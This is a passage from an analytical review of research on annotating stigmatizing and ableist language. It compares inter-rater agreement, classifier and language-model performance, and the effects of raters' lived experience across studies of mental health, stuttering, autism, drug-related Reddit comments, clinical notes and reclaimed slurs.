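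Baes and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained on another team's labels would work on the benchmark. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on interviews in which people answered a chatbot's questions about a fictional person with depression, using the other team's stigma labels for the answers. The model reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 on interviews it hadn't seen, but only 0.30 on the benchmark. It flagged about three quarters of the benchmark texts, and those were slightly less likely to be stigmatizing than texts picked at random. Much of the drop probably comes from the change of material, since the chatbot asked people directly about their attitudes, while most of the benchmark's news and Reddit texts only mention a condition. The two teams also defined stigma differently, which may explain some of the drop.

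### Stuttering and autism

Raters agreed much more in the Turkish stuttering project. All four raters independently labeled 645 randomly selected posts as stigmatizing, contextual or supportive. They all agreed on 427 posts (66.2%) and split three to one on 178. On the other 40, no more than two raters chose the same label. Fleiss' kappa was 0.66. All four had clinical and academic experience with stuttering, and one of them stutters.

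Dölek and Sadeghzadeh then asked an outside reviewer who stutters to label 750 random posts using the same three labels. The reviewer's labels matched the team's final ones for 628 posts (83.7%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. The reviewer agreed with the team about as well as the team's own raters agreed with each other. If the random samples had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, both kappas should be higher, at roughly 0.72 and 0.75, so the published figures may understate the agreement. The remaining disagreements were often about whether a mention was neutral or supportive, about quoted stigma, and about subtle suggestions that people who stutter are incompetent.

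Ableism, the devaluing of disabled people, overlaps heavily with stigma, and raters found it much harder to agree on. In *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024), nine student volunteers labeled 2,400 Reddit sentences, mostly about autism, as ableist toward autistic people or not. They could also mark a sentence as unrelated or needing more context, which the researchers merged with "not ableist" to calculate agreement. The students first attended an orientation on the history of prejudice against autistic people, and at least three identify as neurodivergent. Each sentence went to a team of three, who saw the neighboring sentences, could discuss the work and could change earlier labels. Even so, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.13, 0.31 and 0.19 in the three teams.

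The next table sets these results beside the others. The last column is calculated from the published figures, except for the 66%.

| Project | Choice | Published coefficient | Texts on which two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baes and colleagues | Stigma or not | AC1 0.40 (Fleiss' kappa about 0.2) | 66% |
| Dölek and Sadeghzadeh | Three labels | Fleiss' kappa 0.66 | 81–82% |
| Rizvi and colleagues | Ableist or not | Fleiss' kappa 0.13 to 0.31 | About 81% |

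Pairs of students agreed 81% of the time, about as often as pairs of Turkish raters, but their kappas were far lower because only 14% of the students' labels were "ableist". Most of their agreement was about sentences that neither student called ableist. When one student called a sentence ableist, a second student did so only about a third of the time, which is very low agreement for anyone who wants to find ableist sentences.

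Rizvi and colleagues found that the most disputed sentences tended to use medical language or stereotypes, or to need more context. One example is "Is anyone here a High Functioning Autist?" Many autistic people object to "high functioning" because it ranks people by their usefulness, but the writer may well be autistic and looking for company, and the final label was "not ableist". More context could settle that case, but it would help less with "Autism or ADHD or otherwise, you still have to learn basic etiquette." One rater noted that the writer expects autistic people to learn other people's manners but expects nothing of others in return. Someone else could read the sentence as ordinary advice for everyone, and knowing more about the writer would not necessarily change either reader's mind.

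The paper also reports "self-agreement" scores, which average −0.06 in a preliminary study and 0.21 for the final dataset. The score almost certainly measures agreement between raters. Rizvi and colleagues don't define it, but they give 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the three teams' kappas have exactly that mean and standard deviation. The low scores are therefore no evidence about whether individual raters would repeat their own labels.

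Language models matched the majority label poorly. GPT-4o, the best of the six that Rizvi and colleagues tried, had a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.25, and the others had a precision between 0.11 and 0.17. Rizvi and colleagues conclude that such models are too poorly aligned with human judgment to label this kind of text. Yet GPT-4o's kappa with the majority label was 0.28, higher than the students' average kappa with each other, which was 0.21. This comparison favors the model somewhat, because the majority label of three raters is more stable than any one rater's labels. Still, a classifier could hardly match human judgment closely when the raters disagreed so much with each other.

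### Stigma in arguments about vaccines

*Stigma Annotation Scheme and Stigmatized Language Detection in Health-Care Discussions* (Straton, Jang and Ng, 2020) shows how agreement changed while a team was still working out its categories. The team collected comments from two large Facebook pages, one for vaccination and one against it. In a pilot, six raters labeled 100 comments from the anti-vaccination page before reading any instructions. Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.12 to 0.37.

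The first instructions divided stigma into twelve categories, such as "irrational judgement" and unfounded suspicion of a hidden agenda. They did not significantly improve agreement, partly because the categories overlapped and having so many confused the raters. With a revised version that had nine categories and clearer definitions, agreement ranged from 0.16 to 0.50. Raters from the same country, and raters with similar political views, agreed more with each other. Six people are too few to measure such an effect, but the pattern fits the idea that judgments of stigma depend partly on the rater's outlook. For the full dataset, the team reduced the scheme to two kinds of stigma, hostility and overgeneralization, plus "not stigma" and a label for missing context.

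The scheme defines stigma very broadly. Its examples of stigma include "IOW pharma is a bunch of criminals", although drug companies are the kind of powerful target that Link and Phelan wanted to exclude. Raters with a narrower idea of stigma would have to set that idea aside to follow the scheme.

Thirteen trained raters, mostly with backgrounds in social science or health care, labeled the anti-vaccination comments, with three raters per comment. The project also used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Their education was unknown, and the researchers initially treated them as non-experts. Straton and colleagues then removed the comments on which raters had not reached a consensus, which cut the dataset by 39%, from 4,502 comments to 2,761. They later trained a neural network that predicted the labels accurately, and took this as confirmation that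 the annotation had succeeded. But the network was used only on comments that raters agreed on, so its accuracy shows that a program can learn the clear cases. It doesn't show how the network would classify the comments they removed.

### Clinical notes

Stigma in doctors' notes comes more often from phrasing, such as wording that casts doubt on what a patient reported, than from insults, which are rare. Raters can agree well about such wording if the task is defined narrowly enough.

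Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, took notes from the Johns Hopkins hospital system in Maryland and from a hospital in Boston. They began with lists of potentially stigmatizing terms from two earlier studies and extracted every match with up to ten words on each side. Physicians and a research assistant then sorted about 10,000 of these excerpts. Depending on the term, they answered one of three questions:

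- Does the phrase express disbelief in the patient's account, or describe the patient as difficult?
- Does it present the patient's compliance with medical advice negatively, neutrally or positively?
- Is a description of the patient's behavior or manner negative, neutral or positive?

Raters could also exclude an excerpt from the first and third questions. At least two people labeled nearly every excerpt, but agreement was high enough that the team let a single rater label a few Boston excerpts.

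Classifiers did well too. Harrigian and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. The version adapted to clinical text reached a macro-F1 between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the question and the hospital. Part of this success comes from the preselected terms. A program that ignored the context and gave each term its most common label reached between 0.55 and 0.83. For descriptions of patients in the Boston notes, it scored 0.83, close to BERT's 0.86. Context mattered much more for credibility, where BERT beat this program by more than 0.2 at both hospitals.

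They also tested each classifier on notes from the other hospital. Macro-F1 was always lower than for a classifier trained at that hospital, by 0.03 to 0.08. Some of the errors came from differences between the patients. Many people in the Boston intensive care unit were incapacitated, so their notes often described relatives, and a classifier trained at Johns Hopkins could misclassify these as descriptions of the patient. The loss is much smaller than the drop from 0.92 to 0.30 when Baes and colleagues moved a classifier from chatbot interviews to their own benchmark. The hospital experiment used the same list of terms, the same questions and the same team of raters for both sets of notes.

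An earlier classifier from Sun and colleagues (2022), which Harrigian and colleagues describe, scored even higher, with an F1 of 0.935. It also started from a word list, and raters only had to mark each match as positive, negative or out of context. Sun and colleagues did not report how well the matched words alone would have predicted those labels, so it is hard to know how much of the score depended on using the context.

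### Why the figures differ so much

The choice of texts explains part of the spread in agreement. In the hospital project, raters only had to classify phrases already flagged by a word list. If a doctor conveyed contempt without using a listed term, no rater saw the passage, so the figures don't include any disagreement about it. In their last round, Baes and colleagues instead looked for texts on which three language models disagreed. Their raters would surely have agreed more often on a random sample, where most texts contained no stigma.

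Narrow questions also make agreement easier. A physician can decide whether a note presents a patient as ignoring medical advice without having any opinion about stigma. The research team made the difficult judgment when it wrote the categories, by deciding that such a description can be stigmatizing. Psychologists answering "Does this text contain stigma?" have to make that judgment again for every text. Even in the Turkish project, raters answered a narrower question than that, because every post mentioned stuttering and the guidelines listed the main ways of demeaning people who stutter.

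Shared training probably matters too, though the evidence is mixed. The Turkish raters all came from speech and language therapy. In the autism project, students who finished labeling soon after the orientation agreed more with the others, which Rizvi and colleagues interpret as a sign that the training worked. This is weak evidence, because there were only nine students and those who finished early may have differed in other ways. The psychologists also came from a single field, but the newest member of their team saw stigma more than twice as often as the others.

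Raters agree more if they discuss their labels before agreement is measured. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh avoided this in their sample of 645 posts by recording all the labels before the raters discussed them. Bouzoubaa and colleagues repeated their labeling of drug-related posts until they agreed well enough, so their final agreement figure partly reflects when they chose to stop.

None of these projects varied one condition at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. The hospital excerpts differed from the mental health texts in nearly every respect.

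### Agreement among raters and acceptance by others

High agreement is useful because it shows that several people can apply a rule in the same way. Other researchers can then check the labels, and a classifier has something consistent to learn. A count of stigmatizing notes would be hard to trust if two physicians using the same categories kept getting different totals.

Raters can apply a rule consistently even if the people it concerns would reject it. The hospital raters were physicians and a research assistant, and physicians wrote most of the notes. US law now gives patients free access to their clinical notes, and some patients may feel insulted by a phrase that every physician on the team would call neutral. The agreement score doesn't reflect patients' opinions because the raters did not include patients. Similarly, Baes and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't directly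 include the views of people with mental illness, who may notice different kinds of stigma than researchers do.

The Turkish project went further by including a rater and an outside reviewer, both of whom stutter. The reviewer's labels matched the team's 83.7% of the time, which is encouraging, but this result comes from one person using the team's existing label definitions. If a post quoted a cruel joke about stuttering without taking sides, a reviewer following the instructions would label it contextual. That would count as agreement with the team even if the joke hurt the reviewer.

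## The Reddit study of stigma and lived experience

The Turkish project compared its labels with those of one outside reviewer who stutters. For *Lived Experience Matters*, Giorgi, Bellew and colleagues (2024) had Reddit comments about drugs rated by hundreds of people, more than half of whom reported using drugs. The team, mostly from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, wanted to know whether people with lived experience see stigma where others don't, and whether a classifier could learn to label comments as they would. They defined lived experience as either recent drug use or knowing someone who has had treatment, and measured the two separately.

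Giorgi and colleagues posted a first version in February 2023. Its sample sizes, exclusions and test scores match those in the published version, which adds agreement coefficients.

### Comments and questions

The team started with 1.66 billion Reddit comments from 2019 and kept those with a drug-related word, excluding false matches such as "red pill" and "weed out". Two substance use researchers read 1,000 of the remaining comments and agreed that 61% were about drugs. The team then dropped words that usually meant something else, such as "pot" and "joint", but kept "acid", although it referred to the drug in only 41% of the comments containing it. Finally, they drew 5,000 comments at random, of which nearly half contained "drug" and 15% contained "weed".

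The raters were US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earned $2.50 for a task meant to take ten minutes. They began with a survey that asked, among other things, how many times in the past 30 days they had used an illegal drug, or a prescription medication for nonmedical reasons. It also asked whether anyone close to them had ever had treatment or attended a support group for a drug or alcohol problem. They then had a short training with a definition of stigma and a quiz, and nobody was excluded based on the quiz. According to the quiz, "mentions of" prejudice, discrimination or stereotypes might all be stigmatizing language. Taken literally, that includes a comment that only reports discrimination.

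Each worker then read 20 comments. For each comment, they answered yes or no to whether the drug-related words were about drugs and, if so, whether the comment contained stigmatizing language. Halfway through, they saw an attention check, an invented comment that described a "20 year old crackhead" as a thief who belongs in jail. Workers passed by answering yes to both questions.

Giorgi and colleagues acknowledge that this order could have influenced the labels. Someone who has just reported illegal drug use may read the next 20 comments as remarks about people like themselves. The team put the survey first because they would have lost data if workers had skipped it at the end. They did not vary the order, so the effect of answering the survey first is unknown. The definition is less of a problem for comparing groups, because every worker saw the same one.

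### The 165 removed workers

Of the 704 workers who started, 565 finished the task, completed the survey and passed the attention check. They gave 9,392 stigma ratings on 4,600 comments, and 65% of the ratings were "stigmatizing", a high share for a random sample of Reddit comments about drugs. The team then removed 165 workers who had called at least 95% of their comments stigmatizing. This left 400 workers with 6,147 ratings on 3,802 comments, and the share of "stigmatizing" ratings fell to 47%.

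The figures for the removed workers below come from subtracting the published totals after the cut from those before it.

| | 400 workers kept | 165 workers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported drug use in past 30 days | 212 (53%) | 157 (95%) |
| Knew someone who had treatment | 259 (65%) | 123 (75%) |
| Stigma ratings per worker (20 comments shown) | 15.4 | 19.7 |
| Ratings that were "stigmatizing" | 47% | About 99% |

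Both versions of the study give the first figure as 37.5%, which is 212 divided by the original 565 workers instead of the remaining 400.

The cut removed 43% of the workers who reported drug use and 4% of the others. If the removed workers were sincere, the study discarded many of the people whose views it was meant to center, specifically those who saw the most stigma. If they were careless, their answers about drug use are as doubtful as their labels, and the comparison made before the cut exaggerates the difference between the groups.

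Giorgi and colleagues considered the ratings useful but removed them because they unbalanced the data. They point out that these workers passed the attention check, completed the survey and did not always say that a comment was about drugs. They also argue that careless workers should be spread evenly across demographic groups, but this pattern appeared only among workers who used drugs or knew someone with a substance use disorder.

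The attention check is weak evidence because a worker who answers yes to everything passes it. The argument that careless workers are spread evenly across groups fails if they also fill in the survey carelessly. Workers answered the drug use question with a number, and anyone who entered a number above zero counted as a drug user. Careless workers would therefore be overrepresented in that group, even if they didn't use drugs.

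Surveys have found this kind of false claim to group membership. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 Americans whether they had done four things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one. These respondents were especially common among people who claimed to be under 30 or Hispanic, probably falsely in many cases. Removing them cut the share of respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. These trap questions work because the honest answer is no, whereas the honest answer to the Reddit study's check is yes.

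Mechanical Turk has the same problem. In *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”*, 25% of 6,832 workers reported having a health condition that the researchers had made up. Those workers had all successfully completed at least 95% of 500 earlier tasks, while the Reddit study required only an 80% approval rating and 100 approved tasks. The article also cites research in which people who reported taking "Bindro", a drug that doesn't exist, tended to report more use of real drugs.

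Careless answers can create a link between two unrelated measures. King, Kim and McCabe (2018), in *Random responses inflate statistical estimates in heavily skewed addictions data*, warn that random answers are a particular problem in substance use research, where most people who answer honestly report little or no use. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, describe the same problem in psychiatric questionnaires, where people who answer carelessly appear to have more symptoms.

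A habit of agreeing can have a similar effect. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, reanalyzed three large online studies in which people answered psychiatric questionnaires and rated their confidence in simple decisions. People who gave high ratings on the questionnaires also gave high confidence ratings. But confidence was more strongly associated with agreeing with "I feel nervous and restless" than with disagreeing with "I feel pleasant", although both answers indicate anxiety. Much of the link therefore came from how people used the scales. In the Reddit study, a similar habit could create an association between reporting drug use and answering "yes" to stigma.

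The removed workers' ratings fit this explanation. These workers reached the stigma question for an average of 19.7 of their 20 comments, assuming that nobody did the task twice, so they almost always said that the drug words were about drugs. "Acid" alone should have produced more exceptions, and the other workers found several in every batch. The reported drug use is also suspicious. Giorgi and colleagues cite a national survey in which 22% of people aged 12 or older used substances in 2021, but 65% of their 565 workers reported use within the past month. A task about drugs may attract people who use them, but probably not enough to triple the rate.

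Some details suggest that not all the removed workers were careless. A quarter of them said they did not know anyone who had had treatment, so they did not answer yes to everything. A worker in a hurry also had a reason to say comments were not about drugs, because that answer skipped the stigma question and its five-second delay. Some may have sincerely thought that almost any casual talk about drugs demeans people who use them. Most were probably careless, but there is no way to tell from the data which ones. The team could have found out more by showing some comments twice, or by adding a check whose right answer was "not stigmatizing".

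### Agreement among the workers

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12 for all workers. If that covers the 400 who remained, as its place in the article implies, two workers who rated the same comment agreed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Alpha differed sharply by drug use but hardly at all by gender or race.

| Characteristic | Alpha among workers with it | Alpha among workers without it |
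|---|---|---|
| Used drugs in past 30 days | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Knew someone who had treatment | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Female | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| African American | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Giorgi and colleagues conclude that people with lived experience see more stigma but disagree about where it is. This is plausible, since the survey question put very different people in one group. Someone who smokes cannabis on weekends counts as a drug user, as does someone who injects heroin every day, but someone who quit heroin two months ago does not.

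Careless answers would also lower alpha. Suppose that the drug-using workers who read the comments agreed with each other as well as the other workers did, with an alpha of 0.31, and that the rest answered at random with the same share of yeses. Alpha would fall to 0.09 if only about 54% of the ratings came from workers who read the comments, because a pair of ratings adds agreement beyond chance only when both are genuine (0.54 × 0.54 × 0.31 ≈ 0.09). The other 46% would be a lot of careless ratings to remain after the cut, so real differences of opinion probably explain part of the gap.

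The coefficients also rest on fewer comparisons than the size of the dataset suggests. The team wanted three ratings per comment but got an average of 1.6, so at least 38% of the comments had only one rating and at most 31% had three. Comments with one rating contribute nothing to alpha, and agreement within a group can be measured only on comments rated by at least two of its members. The study gives no margins of error for the coefficients.

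With so few ratings, a majority vote would often have been one person's opinion or a tie. Giorgi and colleagues instead trained a model to predict each worker's own label, so this is rater-level evaluation.

### How jury learning works

The method comes from Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, who developed it for toxic comments. They adapted the kind of program that recommends films by combining information about the film, the viewer's demographic group and the viewer's own past ratings. In the Reddit study, it works as follows:

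1. A language model called BERTweet, trained on Twitter posts, turns the comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The worker's age, gender, race, drug use and acquaintance with someone who had treatment supply the group information.
3. Each worker also has an individual code, which lets the model learn how that person's labels differ from those of similar workers.
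4. A network combines all three and predicts whether this worker would call this comment stigmatizing. Part of the network multiplies the inputs together, so that the same word can count differently for different readers.
5. The user of the system specifies a jury of 12, for example six people who use drugs and six who don't. The program picks workers who fit, predicts their votes and takes the majority.
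6. It repeats the vote with many other randomly drawn juries of the same composition, so that the result doesn't depend on which 12 workers it happened to pick.

The jurors are simulations of real raters, and they do not deliberate. The user chooses the jury, and that choice is a value judgment.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people for toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard model that ignored who was rating missed an individual's rating by 0.90 points on average. Adding group information reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the individual codes reduced it to 0.61, so most of the improvement came from accounting for differences between people in the same groups. The team also asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 usable juries changed about 14% of the standard model's decisions on whether a comment was toxic, mostly on comments the original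 raters had disagreed about.

That experiment used more than half a million ratings, while Giorgi and colleagues had about 6,000, or roughly 15 per worker. Gordon and colleagues also first trained the language model on a large set of toxic comments. Giorgi and colleagues skipped this step because they did not want the model to confuse toxicity with stigma.

### How well the model predicted the labels

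Giorgi and colleagues trained the model on 4,761 ratings of 3,042 comments and tested it on 1,386 ratings of the other 760. For comparison, they trained simpler models. One counted individual words, and another counted words in the 73 categories of LIWC, a dictionary psychologists use to analyze text.

| Information used | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the most frequent label) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
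| LIWC categories | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| LIWC categories and demographics | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Individual words | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Individual words and demographics | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| BERTweet | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| BERTweet and demographics | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| BERTweet, demographics and rater identity | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

"Demographics" here includes the two answers about drugs. According to the abstract, including demographics gives an AUC of 0.69, "a 17% increase over modeling language alone". The increase from 0.59 to 0.69 is ten points, or 17% of 0.59, but only half of it came from demographics and the other half came from the individual codes. Some of that gain may reflect which workers often say yes, since this raises an AUC calculated over all workers together even if the model is no better at distinguishing between comments.

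The simple word count did surprisingly well, reaching an AUC of 0.67 with demographics, more than BERTweet with the same information and only two points below the full model. The team did not try adding rater identity to the word count, so the results don't show that the more complex model was necessary. The comparison may be unfair to BERTweet. Its AUC equals its accuracy in every row, which would happen if the team had calculated AUC from yes-or-no predictions on balanced data. Graded scores might have given it a higher AUC.

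The model was tested on new comments, but its training data included an average of about 12 labels from each worker, so 0.69 measures how well it predicts workers whose other labels it was trained on. For someone new, such as a moderator who has never labeled anything, the model would have only survey answers, and 0.64 is probably a better guide. The test comments also had more ratings each than the training comments, an average of 1.8 against 1.6. A random split is unlikely to produce a difference that large, and the study doesn't explain it.

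Giorgi and colleagues conclude that programs can identify stigma toward people who use drugs. Their models did better than chance, but even the full model got nearly a third of the labels wrong. A platform that used it to remove posts would make many mistakes, even as judged by the workers whose labels trained it.

### Changing the jury

The team then applied the model to 10,000 new comments. For each comment, they simulated juries with zero to 12 drug-using jurors, drawing 10,000 random juries for each number. A jury called the comment stigmatizing if at least seven jurors did. The team flagged the comment if at least half of the juries called it stigmatizing, then repeated the count with stricter thresholds, up to 100%. They also ran the simulation varying the number of women, African American jurors, and jurors who knew someone in treatment.

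The share of flagged comments grew as more jury seats went to people who used drugs or knew someone in treatment. It grew only slightly when more jurors were women or African American. Giorgi and colleagues had thought that members of other marginalized groups might also be more likely to recognize this stigma, but found little evidence that they were.

The size of these changes is hard to interpret, because voting magnifies differences between jurors. Suppose each drug-using juror has a 55% chance of calling a comment stigmatizing, and each other juror a 45% chance. A jury of only drug users would reach seven votes about 53% of the time, and a jury without any would do so about 26% of the time. If flagging the comment requires at least half of the juries to reach seven votes, the juries of drug users would flag it and the juries without any would not, even though individual jurors differ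 by only ten percentage points.

The simulated juries are also not independent evidence that drug users see more stigma, because no one rated the 10,000 comments. The model learned from the 400 workers that those who reported drug use said yes more often, and it applied that pattern to the new comments. Some of these comments may not have been about drugs. By the team's description, they came from the earlier pool that still included words like "pot" and "joint", and only 61% of the comments the team checked in that pool concerned drugs.

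### Words that the groups read differently

To find out which language mattered, the team compared juries made up only of drug users with juries that had none. They counted a comment as stigmatizing for a group if at least 90% of that group's juries judged it stigmatizing.

Both groups tended to find stigma in comments with swearing, anger and other negative emotions. The same was true of comments with words for other people, such as "he", "she" and "they", and with "addicts", "dealers" and words about children, parents and schools. "Meth" was the only specific drug among the shared words. These words fit Link and Phelan's idea that stigma separates "them" from "us", although the links between single words and the label were weak to modest.

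Comments that only the drug-using juries flagged were more likely to contain "I", "weed", "acid" and "coke". Giorgi and colleagues infer that people who use drugs see stigma in comments about specific drugs and in comments where writers refer to themselves. Someone who uses drugs might well recognize self-stigma in "I only do coke because I can't handle being sober", while others could read it as a statement of fact.

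A group with a lower threshold, which says yes more often to everything, would produce much the same list. The extra comments it flagged would mostly be ordinary talk about common drugs, often in the first person, and "weed", "acid" and "coke" were the three most common names of specific drugs in the labeled sample. A few of the drug-using juries' extra comments may have been about soft drinks, since "acid" and "coke" are ambiguous and these comments contained more words from LIWC's category for eating and drinking. Reading a sample of the comments would help decide between the explanations, but the study doesn't include examples.

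### The difference that remains after the cut

The strongest result is the difference in how often workers saw stigma, which Giorgi and colleagues tested only among the 565 workers, before the cut. The t statistic was 48.4 for drug use and 16.4 for knowing someone in treatment, while the differences by gender and race were not significant. A value of 48.4 makes sense only if the test treated all 9,392 ratings as independent, although each worker gave many of them. It therefore overstates the certainty, but it implies that workers who reported drug use called roughly 80% of comments stigmatizing, compared with about 35% for the others.

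Subtracting the removed workers' ratings leaves approximately 60% and 30%, so those workers account for only about a third of the difference. Some careless workers surely remained, since anyone who said yes to 18 of 20 comments stayed in the sample. The survey may also have primed those who had just reported drug use. Still, the remaining 30-point difference is large enough that lived experience likely affects how readily people see stigma, although a study that checked for careless answers and varied the question order could find a smaller effect.

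The study also gives stronger evidence that the label depends on who assigns it. Adding information about the workers improved prediction by four to six points of AUC for all three ways of representing the text. A dataset with only one label per comment would not have revealed this dependence, whether it came from the workers' perspectives or their habits.

BERTweet dates from 2020, so its AUC of 0.59 from text alone is a poor guide to how well a language model from 2026 would predict the same labels. A better model given only the text would still assign each comment a single score, and these workers agreed so little (alpha of 0.12) that no single score could match most of them closely.

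## How targets of stigma and other people judge the same texts

Careless answers may account for part of the difference between drug users and other workers in the Reddit study. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025; first posted in 2024) gives firmer evidence that targets of stigma see more of it. In that study, 130 people with disabilities and 60 people without rated social media comments from 1 to 10, separately for toxicity and ableism.

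Of the 200 comments, 175 were ableist. They came from posts in which disabled people complained about something they had been told, and from accounts in earlier research. The other 25 had nothing to do with disability or described someone's own experience of it, such as "I can't wear masks due to a cardiac issue". Each participant read up to ten comments, and each comment received an average of about six ratings from disabled people and three from others.

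Phutane and colleagues gave the same comments to three toxicity classifiers and four language models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1). The language models were current in 2024 and are now several generations old. The table shows average ratings.

| | Ableist comments: toxicity | Ableist comments: ableism | Other comments: toxicity | Other comments: ableism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
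| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.55 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.97 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 2.53 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.06 | 3.21 |
| Perspective (Google) | 3.34 | – | 1.90 | – |
| Azure AI (Microsoft) | 3.39 | – | 1.34 | – |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.03 | – | 2.21 | – |

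Disabled people rated the ableist comments about one point higher than non-disabled people did, on both scales. On the other comments, the two groups' ableism ratings were almost identical. This counts against a general habit of answering "yes" or giving high ratings, the explanation that was hard to rule out on Reddit. However, 25 comments is a small sample, and most of the examples in the article are so harmless that nobody had much reason to rate them highly.

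The choice of comments also made a gap more likely, because disabled people had already objected to many of the 175 and other disabled people would probably object too. The gap might be smaller in a random sample of comments about disability.

The toxicity classifiers gave far lower scores than either group, but their scores don't mean the same thing as a person's rating. Perspective estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, and a 30% chance of that is different from mild toxicity. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they compare only the order of the comments. The classifiers' correlations with disabled people's toxicity ratings were 0.36 for Perspective, 0.56 for Azure and 0.57 for OpenAI. The language models' correlations on the ableist comments were no better, at 0.36 to 0.51, though the classifiers' figures may cover all 200 comments, not just the ableist ones,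 which would make the classifiers look better. The language models were much closer to disabled people's average rating, but they weren't clearly better at telling which comments were worst.

Each group of people gave nearly the same average rating for toxicity as for ableism. All four language models rated the ableist comments lower for toxicity than for ableism, by an average of 0.2 points for Gemini and 1.7 for Claude. Claude apparently detected ableism but often treated it as less harmful than disabled people did. A platform that used such a model to rate only toxicity would miss some comments that the model would rate as ableist.

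The models did worst on compliments. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. The models also overrated the ableism of a comment pointing out that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama gave it 6.0, while disabled people gave it 1.33. The human raters had seen definitions of toxicity and ableism and the models had not, so adding the definitions to the prompt might have reduced some of these differences.

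### Disabled people's views of the models' explanations

The models also generated explanations for their ableism ratings, and Phutane and colleagues asked 40 more disabled people to judge 100 of these explanations. The participants liked that the models recognized common forms of ableism, but they found many explanations vague, cold or condescending. They did not prefer any one model.

Some of the criticism was about missing knowledge. One comment claimed that a blind person can't have migraines triggered by light. Claude replied that this treats disabilities as "mutually exclusive or monolithic". A disabled participant explained that the comment is wrong because many blind people have some vision.

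In other cases the models were harsher than the participants. Gemini described a comment whose writer prayed for God to take away someone's wheelchair as "extremely malicious". One participant thought people who say such things probably don't realize that some wheelchair users will always need one. Participants wanted explanations that would teach the writer something, but several felt the models' explanations offered only condemnation.

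Participants did not compare the models' explanations with explanations written by people, so their answers can't show how many of these complaints they would also have made about a human moderator. Some comments show that participants knew an AI had written the text, which may have affected how cold it seemed.

### Reclaimed slurs

An average for disabled people reveals little about how much they agree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) measured agreement within three communities. They studied the n-word, the b-word for women, and an f-word for gay people. Some of the people these slurs target have reclaimed them, which means they use the words among themselves out of pride or friendship.

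The 21 raters came from networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and each labeled 100 posts containing a slur against their own community. The article is inconsistent about how many raters worked on each slur, but most of its figures fit nine raters for the b-word and six for each of the others. Raters said whether the slur was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. They answered the second question twice, once assuming the post's author belonged to the community and once assuming the author did not.

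The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for both answers and compares the answers with Perspective's "identity attack" score. The gap is the average difference between that score and the share of raters who would report the post, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Slur | Alpha, author inside | Alpha, author outside | Gap, author inside | Gap, author outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
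| B-word | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| N-word | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The speaker's identity is the most obvious context missing from a post with a slur, but members of the same community still disagreed when they all made the same assumption about who was speaking. The posts also lacked other context. For example, two raters interpreted a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

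Whether people would report a post also depends partly on their views about moderation. One interviewee distrusted automated systems after Facebook Marketplace removed their account, as they understood it, because their profile contained the word "trans". But opinions about moderation can't explain all the disagreement, because people also disagreed about whether the slur was derogatory (alpha was only 0.19 to 0.33).

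Chance and colleagues interpret negative values of alpha as systematic disagreement. The −0.06 for the n-word could instead mean that nearly everyone thought posts by outsiders should be reported, since alpha can fall to zero or below when one answer is very common. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought that only Black people should use it, which fits this explanation.

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word were much closer to what raters wanted for outsiders than to what they wanted for Black authors. It never scored a post with that word below 0.40. A moderation system based on these scores would therefore tend to remove posts by Black users that many Black raters would leave up. Perspective also gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once because it contained the f-slur, which is also British slang for a cigarette. The exact gaps between Perspective's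 scores and the raters' preferences are uncertain because, with six raters, one vote changes the share of votes by 0.17.

In seven interviews, raters described differences among people grouped under a label like "LGBTQIA+". A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to gay men who are not trans. That view treats trans people as outsiders who can't reclaim the word, even though it is often used against them. The sample was small and came from one profession, so the alphas may differ in the wider communities. Chance and colleagues also had no raters from outside these communities, so it is unclear whether outsiders would have agreed with each other more.

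### What patients find offensive in medical notes

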